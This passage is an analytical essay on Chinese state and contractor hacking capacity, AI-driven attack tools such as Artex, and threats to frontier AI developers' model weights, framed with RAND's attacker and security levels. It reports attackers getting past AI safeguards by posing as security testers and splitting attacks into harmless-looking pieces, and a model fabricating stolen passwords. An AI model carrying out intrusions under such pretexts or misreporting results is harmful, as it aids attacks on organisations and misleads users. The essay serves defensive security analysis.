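But much of the evidence for the American side of the comparison is missing. *The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, describes how Western security companies balance business interests against national security when they report on Western hackers. There may be clumsy American operations that these companies have chosen not to describe. Bernsen relied heavily on interviews instead, and acknowledges that many of the sources were current or former colleagues. People who sell exploits to American agencies know what those agencies ask for, but the requests may not reflect how carefully the agencies work.

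### Counting the elite teams

No defensible count of China's elite hacking teams exists. Several published numbers look as if they might provide one, but they count other things.

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) collected 1,509 technical reports from 2014 to 2023 and found 603 named threat actors. That count is worldwide, and a name does not necessarily correspond to one team, as the three clusters that Recorded Future linked to i-Soon showed. *Tempted to Classifying APT Actors* (2025), from Japan's cyber incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which someone cited a campaign's name as if it were a group's.

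Other figures measure the size of the workforce. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if the entire staff worked only on China. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of people in the talent pipeline into Chinese state institutions in the hundreds of thousands. That pipeline includes universities and contests that train people for defence as well as attack. A larger pool probably contains more excellent hackers, but nobody knows what fraction reaches that level or how many of the excellent ones work in the same team.

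The estimate of a few hundred good exploit developers worldwide comes closer. Benincasa found that Chinese researchers supplied 27 per cent of the flaws reported to Apple, Microsoft and Android. That figure can't show what share of the developers are Chinese, because one researcher can report many flaws, as Yuki Chen's output shows. Even if 27 per cent of 300 developers were Chinese, or about 80 people, some would never work for the state, and those who did might each supply several teams.

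The estimate of a few hundred is rough. Bernsen attributes it to a company founder, an independent researcher and a former US intelligence official, who may know Western developers better than Chinese ones. The publication's main text also applies the estimate to people who could be trained to write zero-day exploits well, while its summary applies it to people who consistently produce them.

The incident reports point to at least two teams that come close to meeting the definition, Storm-0558 and UNC3886, and UNC5221 is a likely third. No state unit's files have leaked, so the true number could be much higher, especially if Bernsen's interviewees are right that the Chinese government keeps its most sensitive work in-house. Merrigan argues that better pay draws skilled people to private companies, which would put more of the best hackers among contractors. Each account could be true of different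 agencies. Any count would need frequent revision, because people change jobs and AI tools may let ordinary operators do harder work.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population they cannot count directly by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Security companies could try to estimate the number of hacking teams in a similar way, by comparing how often they independently discover the same team. But the companies share clues, so their discoveries are rarely independent, and the method undercounts teams that are good at avoiding detection.

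## AI tools in the hands of ordinary operators

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic noticed hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools, most of them free, and let it look for weaknesses, try passwords and sort stolen data largely by itself. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at only a few points, mainly to approve the next stage. If a model can do that much, an ordinary operator with one might start to match an elite team.

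The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its output.

Critics such as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no addresses or malware traces that others could check. Anthropic also first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. But it also reported unflattering details, including that its own product had helped spies and invented passwords, and the campaigns of 2026 looked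 much like the one it had described.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure counts tasks, so it is a poor measure of the operators' skill. By the same count, people did almost none of the work of QTFY's scanner either. The decisions left to people may have been the ones that needed skill. The group in the report had also posed as a security company testing a client's defences, and had built a system that split its attacks into harmless-looking pieces, which weak hackers would have struggled to do.

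### Artex

In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer using the name Autumn-27 published a ready-made system of this kind, called Artex, for anyone to download. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. The user enters a target and a goal. One AI agent, a model that can act through other software, divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with existing security tools. They record their findings in a shared map of the target, which the first agent uses to plan the next tasks.

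Artex has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were cheap, fairly capable and raised no visible objection when the user described the work as a security test. The FBI wrote that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, said "Even my grandmother can use it" in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026).

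Criminals and state hackers were using Artex by August. In South Korea, attackers used it against financial institutions to steal personal information on about 67,000 people. On 8 October the developer withdrew the code, saying it was meant for learning and authorised tests, and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then others had copied, adapted and translated it, and a commercial version was on sale.

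Early in November, researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control pages that anyone on the internet could reach. Some presumably belonged to legitimate testers, but leaving a control page exposed is a poor habit for a hacker. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers also found security flaws in Artex itself. Operators who cannot hack without Artex are unlikely to notice such flaws.

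Withdrawing one program could not have stopped this kind of hacking. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, a similar system. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as an example of a broader shift towards automated attacks.

### Storm-0940

The best-documented Chinese user of Artex is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group has usually worked since 2021 by trying common passwords on many accounts, attacking internet-facing applications, and then copying email and other data from the victim's cloud services. These are an ordinary operator's methods, though they show some competence with cloud systems.

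From September 2026 the group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, in fields from aerospace to law. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft's finding that most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations". In several cases it gained this access less than three hours after the first sign of targeting.

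In October the group also took over the login credentials of a backup service from ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. Customers had given the service access to their Microsoft 365 accounts, so anyone with its credentials could try to log in to all of them. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes this attack to Storm-0940, partly because ConnectWise had published internet addresses that matched ones Microsoft had seen in its own investigations.

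The number of customers affected is less certain than most reports suggest. The FBI's alert, as published on the bureau's site, describes "access to more than 2,250" customers, but a reprint, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The reprint's wording is safer, because a sign-in attempt shows that the hackers knew about a customer but doesn't prove they got in.

APT10 showed years earlier that attacking a supplier is a good way to reach its customers. In this case, people rather than AI may have chosen that plan and stolen the credentials. Microsoft credits Artex with speeding up the group's use of the access after the credentials were stolen.

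The campaign was also extremely noisy. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone. Forty-eight accounts received over 1,000 failed attempts each, and nearly 98 per cent of all responses were account-lockout notices. In October 2024 Microsoft had described the same group using passwords obtained through a relay network of hijacked home routers. That network tried most accounts only once a day, which few alarms would detect. In this respect Storm-0940's tradecraft became worse after it started using AI. The group may have accepted the greater risk of detection because, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, it could finish before anyone read the alerts.

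### The breaches at American agencies

In November 2026 hackers got into, or appeared to have got into, three systems belonging to the US government.

| System | What officials have confirmed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence system used by the CIA and other agencies | The office of the director of national intelligence confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system | How much data the hackers saw |
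| National Crime Information Center, the FBI's police database | Nothing in public; people briefed on the matter described an investigation | Whether anyone took or changed records |
| Agriculture Department's payments to farmers | The department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced the applications offline | What the hackers wanted there |

On 4 December, unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China had most likely carried out all three breaches with Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the newspaper could not establish how significant the breaches were. No agency has publicly blamed China. The Chinese embassy accused the US of using cybersecurity to smear China.

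YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reports that the officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is weak evidence of a link to China, because Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used the program, including two North Korean ones. SpyCloud, a security company, found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the Chinese working day. This evidence is slightly better, because AI agents can work at any hour, so the pattern presumably comes from the people instructing them. But Taiwan and Malaysia share China's time zone, and Cambodia, where one criminal gang that uses Artex is based, is only an hour behind. Officials may have stronger evidence among the forensic details that they have not released.

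Even if the attribution is right, nobody has said whether the hackers were officers, soldiers or contractors. Knowing which agencies were hit also doesn't tell us how hard the break-ins were. The intelligence system was unclassified. The police database, which Xinhua's *FBI investigating cyberattack on crime database* (2026) describes as a link between federal, state and local forces, has users in many police departments, and any of them could lose a password. Even well-defended organisations have plenty of partner portals, old services and other systems that get less attention from security staff, and the FBI warned in its alert that Artex is good at finding them.

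The number of successes impressed the officials. They told the Times that so many at once was unusual for Chinese hackers, and that AI had probably let them carry out several intrusions in quick succession. An ordinary team could do the same by attacking many agencies and getting into the few that had left a weakness exposed. The three breaches are not enough to judge the team's skill without a count of the agencies that kept the hackers out.

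### More attempts with the same methods

In November, Greig reported Microsoft's conclusion that Artex "does not introduce new attack techniques". It uses common tools and by default does nothing to hide. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told ABC News much the same and added that defenders already know how to stop these attacks.

The effect of automation depends on how well the targets defend themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 organisations have not installed an important fix. A team with time to attack 20 of the 1,000 will get into one on average. With AI agents, it can attack all 1,000 and get into 50. The other 950 are as safe as before, because more attempts do not reopen a flaw that has been fixed.

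The new speed is more dangerous to the 950. When a manufacturer discloses a flaw in its product, every user is exposed until they install the fix. An organisation that always installs fixes within three days is safe from an operator who needs five days to prepare an attack, but not from one whose AI agents need an afternoon. APT40 was already that fast, but it needed skilled programmers. AI could let a future contractor like i-Soon attack on the first day without them.

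*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) also points to a growing volume of attacks. It cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other models for reconnaissance and malware development. Lee reports a smaller rise on Taiwan's government networks, where officials logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. A defender who could cope with the 2024 volume could probably cope with the 2025 volume.

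Lee also describes an attack that went further than scanning. Over four days in early July 2026, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, the sort of data i-Soon used to sell. A small team might have needed weeks to do the same work. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government, although Anthropic had reported government targets the year before. Researchers suspect hackers linked to China. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name anyone.

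Amazon similarly concluded that small groups could now run several campaigns at the same time. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Greig (2026) summarises Amazon's account of several China-linked groups that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, says that in exchange for speed, "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". The locked accounts in Storm-0940's campaign fit this well, as does the FBI's discovery that some operators had left the word "artex" in the traffic they sent to victims. But *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon executives, attackers can blend in even when their tools leave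 recognisable traces. Both views can be true, because an operator can remove a label such as "artex" and change addresses while the speed and number of requests remain visible.

The BRICKSTORM hackers and Salt Typhoon stood out for their judgement after the break-in, so the comparison with elite teams depends more on what AI tools can do at that stage. Cisco Talos has seen these systems automate whole attacks, but in November it described moving through a network without human direction, then choosing and copying data, as the likely next step. The Taiwanese case suggests that AI agents can already do some of this. However, the agent in that case copied personnel records in four days, which does not show that it could stay in a network for a year.

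### AI that finds unknown flaws

Automating known methods does not give ordinary operators the elite teams' scarcest ability, finding unknown flaws and turning them into reliable exploits. AI can do some of this work, however. Google's Big Sleep agent found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. If any contractor could get a zero-day by leaving an AI system running for a week, i-Soon's main weakness would disappear.

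There is little public evidence that Chinese groups have reached this point. TeamT5 saw them generate exploit code with open models, but code for a published flaw is much easier to write than code for one that nobody has described. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) summarises Google's research, which includes a campaign in which attackers went from planning to mass theft in under six hours. Their agents researched flaws, scanned for them and attacked, and a dashboard organised more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. The attackers could have done all of this with known flaws. None of the Artex campaigns is known to have depended on a previously unknown flaw that AI discovered.

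This could be because the groups are not using models to find exploits, or because nobody can tell when they do. Analysts may learn from a victim's records that an exploit worked, and a good analyst may establish that the flaw was previously unknown, but an exploit found by a model looks much like one found by a person. The Chrome exploit kit that several groups shared in 2026 is slight evidence that good exploits were still scarce. Groups that could each produce their own would have less reason to share one and risk all losing it at once.

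Chinese institutions will also affect who benefits. If AI helps Chinese researchers find more software flaws, the state will receive more of them, and officials will still decide who gets them first. Weaker teams would benefit most if flaws became so plentiful that officials stopped rationing them.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and elite teams can no longer use a flaw as a zero-day once it is fixed. But AI also makes it quicker to turn a published fix into an attack. If defenders publish many more fixes, elite teams could therefore lose exploits while ordinary operators gain new ones, which they would use against anyone slow to update.

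### What elite teams can do with the same tools

Elite teams also have AI, and they may gain more from it than ordinary operators do. In the case Anthropic reported, the model reported passwords that did not work. An expert would quickly recognize an implausible result, but a beginner might waste a day on it or set off an alarm by trying to use it. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they may also make subtler ones that only an expert would catch.

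Experts can also choose when not to use AI. A team as sparing with its zero-days as UNC3886 would probably not let an AI agent try a thousand passwords on one account. It could use AI to study a product's code on its own computers, where defenders can't see the work, and then carry out the intrusion slowly by hand. The team would gain speed without the loss of stealth that Lin describes.

Google found that hackers linked to China have installed AI models on cloud systems they had already broken into, which lets them use AI while making their activity harder to detect. Presumably a model running in the victim's own cloud does not have to send requests to an outside company, which might notice them and close the account, as Anthropic did. This method requires much more knowledge than downloading Artex, because the hackers have to set up the model and keep the victim from noticing the extra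 load.

Artex fits the existing division of labour. One engineer knew how to build it, and many people who did not could then use it, just as QTFY's customers used a relay network they could not have built. The tool improves its users' results more than their abilities. Meyers said of such tools that "capability has been outsourced", and an operator who depends on one will struggle when it cannot handle a network.

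A good counterargument is that if the tools become good enough, it may no longer matter whether the operator understands them. Someone using a strong chess program will beat a grandmaster without knowing why the moves work. The argument for the elite teams assumes that human judgement still adds something, which becomes less certain as AI gets better at planning and checking its own work. For now, the locked accounts and the forgotten labels suggest that this assumption still holds.

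The Artex cases do not show that mainly ordinary operators use AI. Investigators recognise Artex because it is conspicuous and leaves characteristic traces. An elite team with its own stealthy system would not appear in these reports, just as elite teams rarely appear in indictments.

### How to tell who gains more

A controlled trial would be the most direct test of whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. Researchers could give both groups the same test networks, some with active defenders, and let half of each group use AI. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as narrowing the gap. Suppose that without AI, beginners get into none of ten networks and experts get into five, and that with AI, beginners get into three and experts get into nine. The beginners can now break into some networks, but the gap has grown from five networks to six. The beginners' gains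 matter most to a badly defended organisation, while a well-defended one would want to know which networks only the experts could enter.

Outside a laboratory, the best way to study AI's effect on operators is to watch groups that analysts knew well before the groups started using AI. Microsoft says that Salt Typhoon, known for its breaches of American telecoms, now uses Artex for reconnaissance, password attacks and attacks on web applications. Nobody has yet seen the group use zero-days of its own. If it starts to, AI would be a plausible explanation, but so would a new supplier. Several groups exploiting different flaws would be better evidence for AI than all of them using the same exploit, since groups that share an exploit usually got it from the same source.

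Exploit prices would be weak evidence of whether AI had made ordinary operators more capable. Prices should fall if those operators can make their own exploits, but also if a few excellent researchers use AI to make ten times as many. Another leak like i-Soon's could distinguish the two. In the i-Soon chats, which date from before the AI boom, the founders often wait for exploits or borrow them. Chats from a similar company in 2027 would show whether its staff still had to ask others for exploits, and how often the ones they made with AI worked.

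## What the mix means for frontier AI developers

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are probably the most valuable thing hackers could steal from a frontier AI developer. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also hold what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Insights are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are also in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads.

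### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published two matching scales that people now often use to discuss AI developers' security. One scale, the operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5), rates an attack by the people, time and money behind it.

| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
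| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

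Each budget covers one operation, and attackers above OC1 start with some infrastructure. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to the definitions, the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe defences meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number. The claims become more tentative at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate or an insider, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

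To assign defences to levels, RAND listed 38 attack methods and collected expert opinion on how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it stops. Eight methods were feasible only for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about the top two classes, so the scale is least certain for elite teams.

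### Where contractors and elite teams fit

The OC levels apply to operations, so one company can appear at several levels. Most of i-Soon's work looks like OC2 or OC3. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for a mailbox, and an engineer thought only four or five colleagues could break into networks. Its chief executive claimed revenue of $9.7 million for all of 2021, slightly less than RAND's upper limit for one OC4 operation.

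RAND's OC levels fit Chinese contractors only loosely, because contractors can get help from the state. As two former classmates, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi would seem to fit OC2, but an MSS officer gave Li a zero-day exploit. China also protects its contractors from foreign courts, an advantage that RAND lists only from OC4 upwards. Dollar budgets are also misleading, since a million dollars pays for more programmers in Chengdu than in California.

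Elite teams mostly belong at OC4, where RAND puts many of the leading state-sponsored groups. This placement is based on their techniques, because nobody has published the headcount or budget of Storm-0558 or UNC3886. Ten outstanding specialists would count as OC3 by size and OC4 by skill. OC5 requires 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of what is public. Storm-0558's knowledge of Microsoft's login system may have been that advanced, but there is no public evidence that so many people worked on the intrusion.

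RAND also assumes that each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. It acknowledges that this combines several factors into one scale, and Chinese groups show how much detail that loses. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, longer than an OC4 operation lasts, using methods that a competent administrator could use. QTFY had a relay network in more than 130 countries but revealed its own name. A developer that plans only for "an OC3 attacker" may therefore prepare for an average attacker that doesn't resemble any real group.

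### How well the developers are defended

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to skilled state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

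Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems. It also said it limits what it publishes about its defences to make them harder for attackers to exploit. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) includes this reply and reports that OpenAI and RAND did not respond to requests for comment.

The objection is partly fair. Someone without access may miss a defence that the company keeps secret, or give it credit for a policy that staff ignore. Such an error could move a company's rating from just below SL3 to just above it. An outsider would be less likely to miss defences good enough for SL4, and Anthropic has conceded that it could not reliably stop the best state hackers.

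According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The company concedes that they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days. It says that no frontier developer can stop these attackers, though it knows its own defences far better than its competitors'.

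Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, which may explain part of the disagreement with Rosen.

Most of the coverage focused on whether the companies could stop a government. But if Rosen is right, they may also be vulnerable to an attack by ten experienced professionals with a million dollars and a few months. Several Chinese contractors could assemble such a team and fund it.

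### Known attempts

The attempts that have become public took much less skill. An ordinary operator could have carried out the one that OpenAI disclosed in October 2024. A group that OpenAI suspected of working from China, and called SweetSpecter, had sent phishing emails to the company's staff. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file containing malware. The malware was a variant of Gh0st RAT, a remote-control program whose code had been public for well over a decade. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails sent to work accounts.

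The security company Proofpoint described a more carefully researched campaign in October 2026. According to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), a group called TA419 emailed an AI policy analyst in February under the name of a senior Anthropic employee, asking for comments on the military use of Claude. From July it posed as former American officials and invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel. It sent malware and fake login requests only in later messages.

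TA419 approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that it was more interested in how the US makes policy than in stealing technology. Technically this was phishing, but the group needed a good spy's skills, which an excellent hacker may lack. It had to know whose name an analyst would trust and what that person might plausibly ask.

Some weaknesses came to light without any known Chinese involvement. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a shared platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the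 same day. Nobody took any model weights, but people with no special standing had used a restricted model through a supplier.

Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports another case, from a bug-hunting programme in September. The case shows that outsiders with an AI model can find flaws in a leading developer's products, although breaking into a chat service falls well short of reaching the servers that store its weights.

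We can learn little about elite teams from this. RAND's interviewees with national security backgrounds said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most of the technology companies where the BRICKSTORM hackers copied source code are still unnamed. If an elite team has tried to steal a model's weights, the attempt could easily still be secret.

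### Insiders and distillation

An employee with access to weights or research does not need to hack anything, so RAND puts insiders at OC3 even though they have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and getting a recruit hired, as well as staff who talk too much at a conference. The MSS has experience with human intelligence, as in Xu Yanjun's pursuit of aircraft-engine secrets.

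Distillation needs even less hacking. A company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company never obtains the rival's weights, and its copy usually has only some of the original's abilities.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens (pieces of text) over millions of exchanges. They bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share and used a grey market of intermediaries to get around bans on Chinese customers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. Collecting data this way takes organisation and money but doesn't require exploiting a software flaw.

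The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that period. The general accusation does not depend on those dates, though it would be stronger if the agencies had published evidence that others could check.

A Chinese laboratory that can get much of what it needs through distillation, by asking a model questions, has less reason to want the weights stolen. Anthropic has been making distillation harder, for instance by showing customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. It acknowledges in its risk report that such measures, along with stricter checks on customers, make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

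### Two hundred attempts and one campaign

RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary operators make 200 attempts in a year to steal a developer's weights, and that each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. Suppose also that one elite team runs a campaign that year with a 20 per cent chance of success.

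The developer then installs security fixes faster, gives staff login keys that phishing cannot capture, and closes forgotten accounts. These changes cut each ordinary attempt's chance of success to 0.001 per cent. The elite team did not depend on those weaknesses, so its chance falls only to 15 per cent.

| Chance of a theft within the year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 200 ordinary attempts | 18% | 0.2% |
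| One elite campaign | 20% | 15% |
| Either | 35% | 15% |

Before the improvements, the 200 ordinary attempts together were almost as dangerous as the elite team's single campaign, but nearly all the remaining danger now comes from that campaign.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attempts are independent. Chinese operators share exploits and suppliers, so attempts that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all 200 attempts use a single method that either works on the developer's systems or does not, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 per cent, the same as for a single attempt.

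A less extreme version is more realistic. In 19 years out of 20, each attempt has the 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding that the developer was aiming for. In the other year, an exploit for a device the developer uses spreads among Chinese groups before there is a fix, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance, so at least one of the 200 will almost certainly get in. Averaged over good and bad years, the chance of a theft is about 5 per cent a year. That is well below the original 18 per cent, but about 25 times the 0.2 per cent that the developer would calculate from its good years.

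In this version the number of attackers hardly matters. Halving it to 100 leaves the yearly chance above 4 per cent, and doubling it adds very little. A tool such as Artex, which mainly multiplies attempts, would therefore do less harm here than a single supplier who hands out a good exploit. The developer gains most by using fewer exposed devices and ensuring that an attacker who takes one over can't get near the weights.

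### Whether ordinary operators still matter

A developer could conclude from the table that it should do the basics well and then worry only about elite teams. This argument suits weights because they are very large files that few people need to copy. Anthropic's published controls include two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run, and limits on how much data can leave the network. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte file. An ordinary operator would have to get past the other controls and then stay unnoticed that long, and many ordinary operators are bad at hiding.

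The argument doesn't hold for many of a developer's other assets. Many insights are short enough to explain in an email, so a limit on outgoing data won't protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts thought even OC1 attackers could feasibly obtain insights in several ways, including through exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems, social engineering (tricking people into helping) and tampering with the software that a developer builds on. i-Soon's business included breaking into mailboxes, and a researcher's mailbox might contain a technique that took a year to discover.

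Attackers can also reach a well-defended developer through its suppliers, such as the companies that rent it computing power, sell it labelled data or give it legal advice. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as it takes on computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Both the data-labelling incident and Storm-0940's attack on ConnectWise began at a supplier.

Ordinary operators can also help elite teams directly. Contractors have handed live access to MSS officers before, as in the European intrusion that Kozy described, and QTFY traded in such access. If a contractor gets into a minor system at an AI developer, the most valuable use of that access may be to pass it on. The elite team would then save its zero-day for a later stage. In the example above, this would link the 200 attempts to the elite campaign, since one success among the 200 could raise the campaign's chance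 of success well above 15 per cent.

The effect of noise is harder to assess. Suppose an elite team sets off two alerts in a month while ordinary attackers and false alarms produce 3,000, and the developer's analysts can investigate 300, chosen at random. They have about a 19 per cent chance of examining at least one of the elite team's alerts. If better defences cut the other alerts to 300, they will almost certainly examine at least one. Stopping ordinary attacks would then do more against the elite team than the table suggests. But the best teams may set off no alerts, because they choose devices that cannot run monitoring software. Noisy groups could cover quiet ones without anyone planning it, and there is no good public evidence that Chinese agencies deliberately use them this way.

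Once a developer and its suppliers have defences well above SL3, elite teams will be almost the only threat to its model weights. According to the available assessments, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached that point yet. Ordinary operators remain a direct threat to insights and internal correspondence.

### Are elite teams too busy?

China may have so few elite teams that it must save them for its most important targets. RAND also says that even the most advanced states run top-priority operations infrequently. If AI developers rank below foreign ministries, defence contractors and telephone networks as targets, they might go years without facing one of these teams.

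The number of campaigns matters a lot. If each campaign has a 15 per cent chance of success, one elite campaign every five years amounts to an average risk of 3 per cent a year, while three independent campaigns in one year give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. Cutting the chance per campaign from 20 to 15 per cent looks modest by comparison.

AI weights may not yet be a top target for Chinese state hackers. Distilling a model is cheaper than stealing it, and a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. Running a large model also takes advanced chips, which American export controls make harder for Chinese companies to buy. TA419, which is clearly interested in AI, targeted policy experts.

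But the scarcity of elite teams protects developers less than a count of teams suggests. There are few leading AI developers, so a country that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year could target all of them and still have most of its capacity left. One team can also work on many victims at once, as the BRICKSTORM hackers did. RAND points out that states reuse exploits, tools and infrastructure, so each further operation costs them much less than the first. A thief who keeps access can also steal the next model, so it matters less that stolen weights go out of date.

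Frontier AI developers are also becoming more valuable targets. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. An intelligence service would want that software and would want to know who else had it. A developer cannot assume that it has the same priority for the MSS now as it did in 2024.

Good defences are worth more when elite hackers are scarce. Suppose an elite team has time for two campaigns a year against a developer, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent. If better defences cut each campaign's chance to 15 per cent and double the time it takes, the team can run only one, and the yearly risk falls to 15 per cent. Most of that improvement comes from using up the team's time. The same defences would achieve less against a state with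 many elite hackers to spare.

The scarcity of elite operators is therefore a reasonable argument against expecting a thousand-person OC5 operation every year. But it does little to make a serious OC4 attempt less likely, and current defences are not built to stop one.

### Which defences follow

Measures against ordinary operators are the cheapest, and many developers probably have most of them already. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels for protecting insights as basic good practice that hardly disrupts work. The third adds divided networks, checks on suppliers and formal programmes to detect insiders. A developer just below SL3 should finish these measures before building more unusual defences, because they also close routes through which a weak group could pass access to a strong one.

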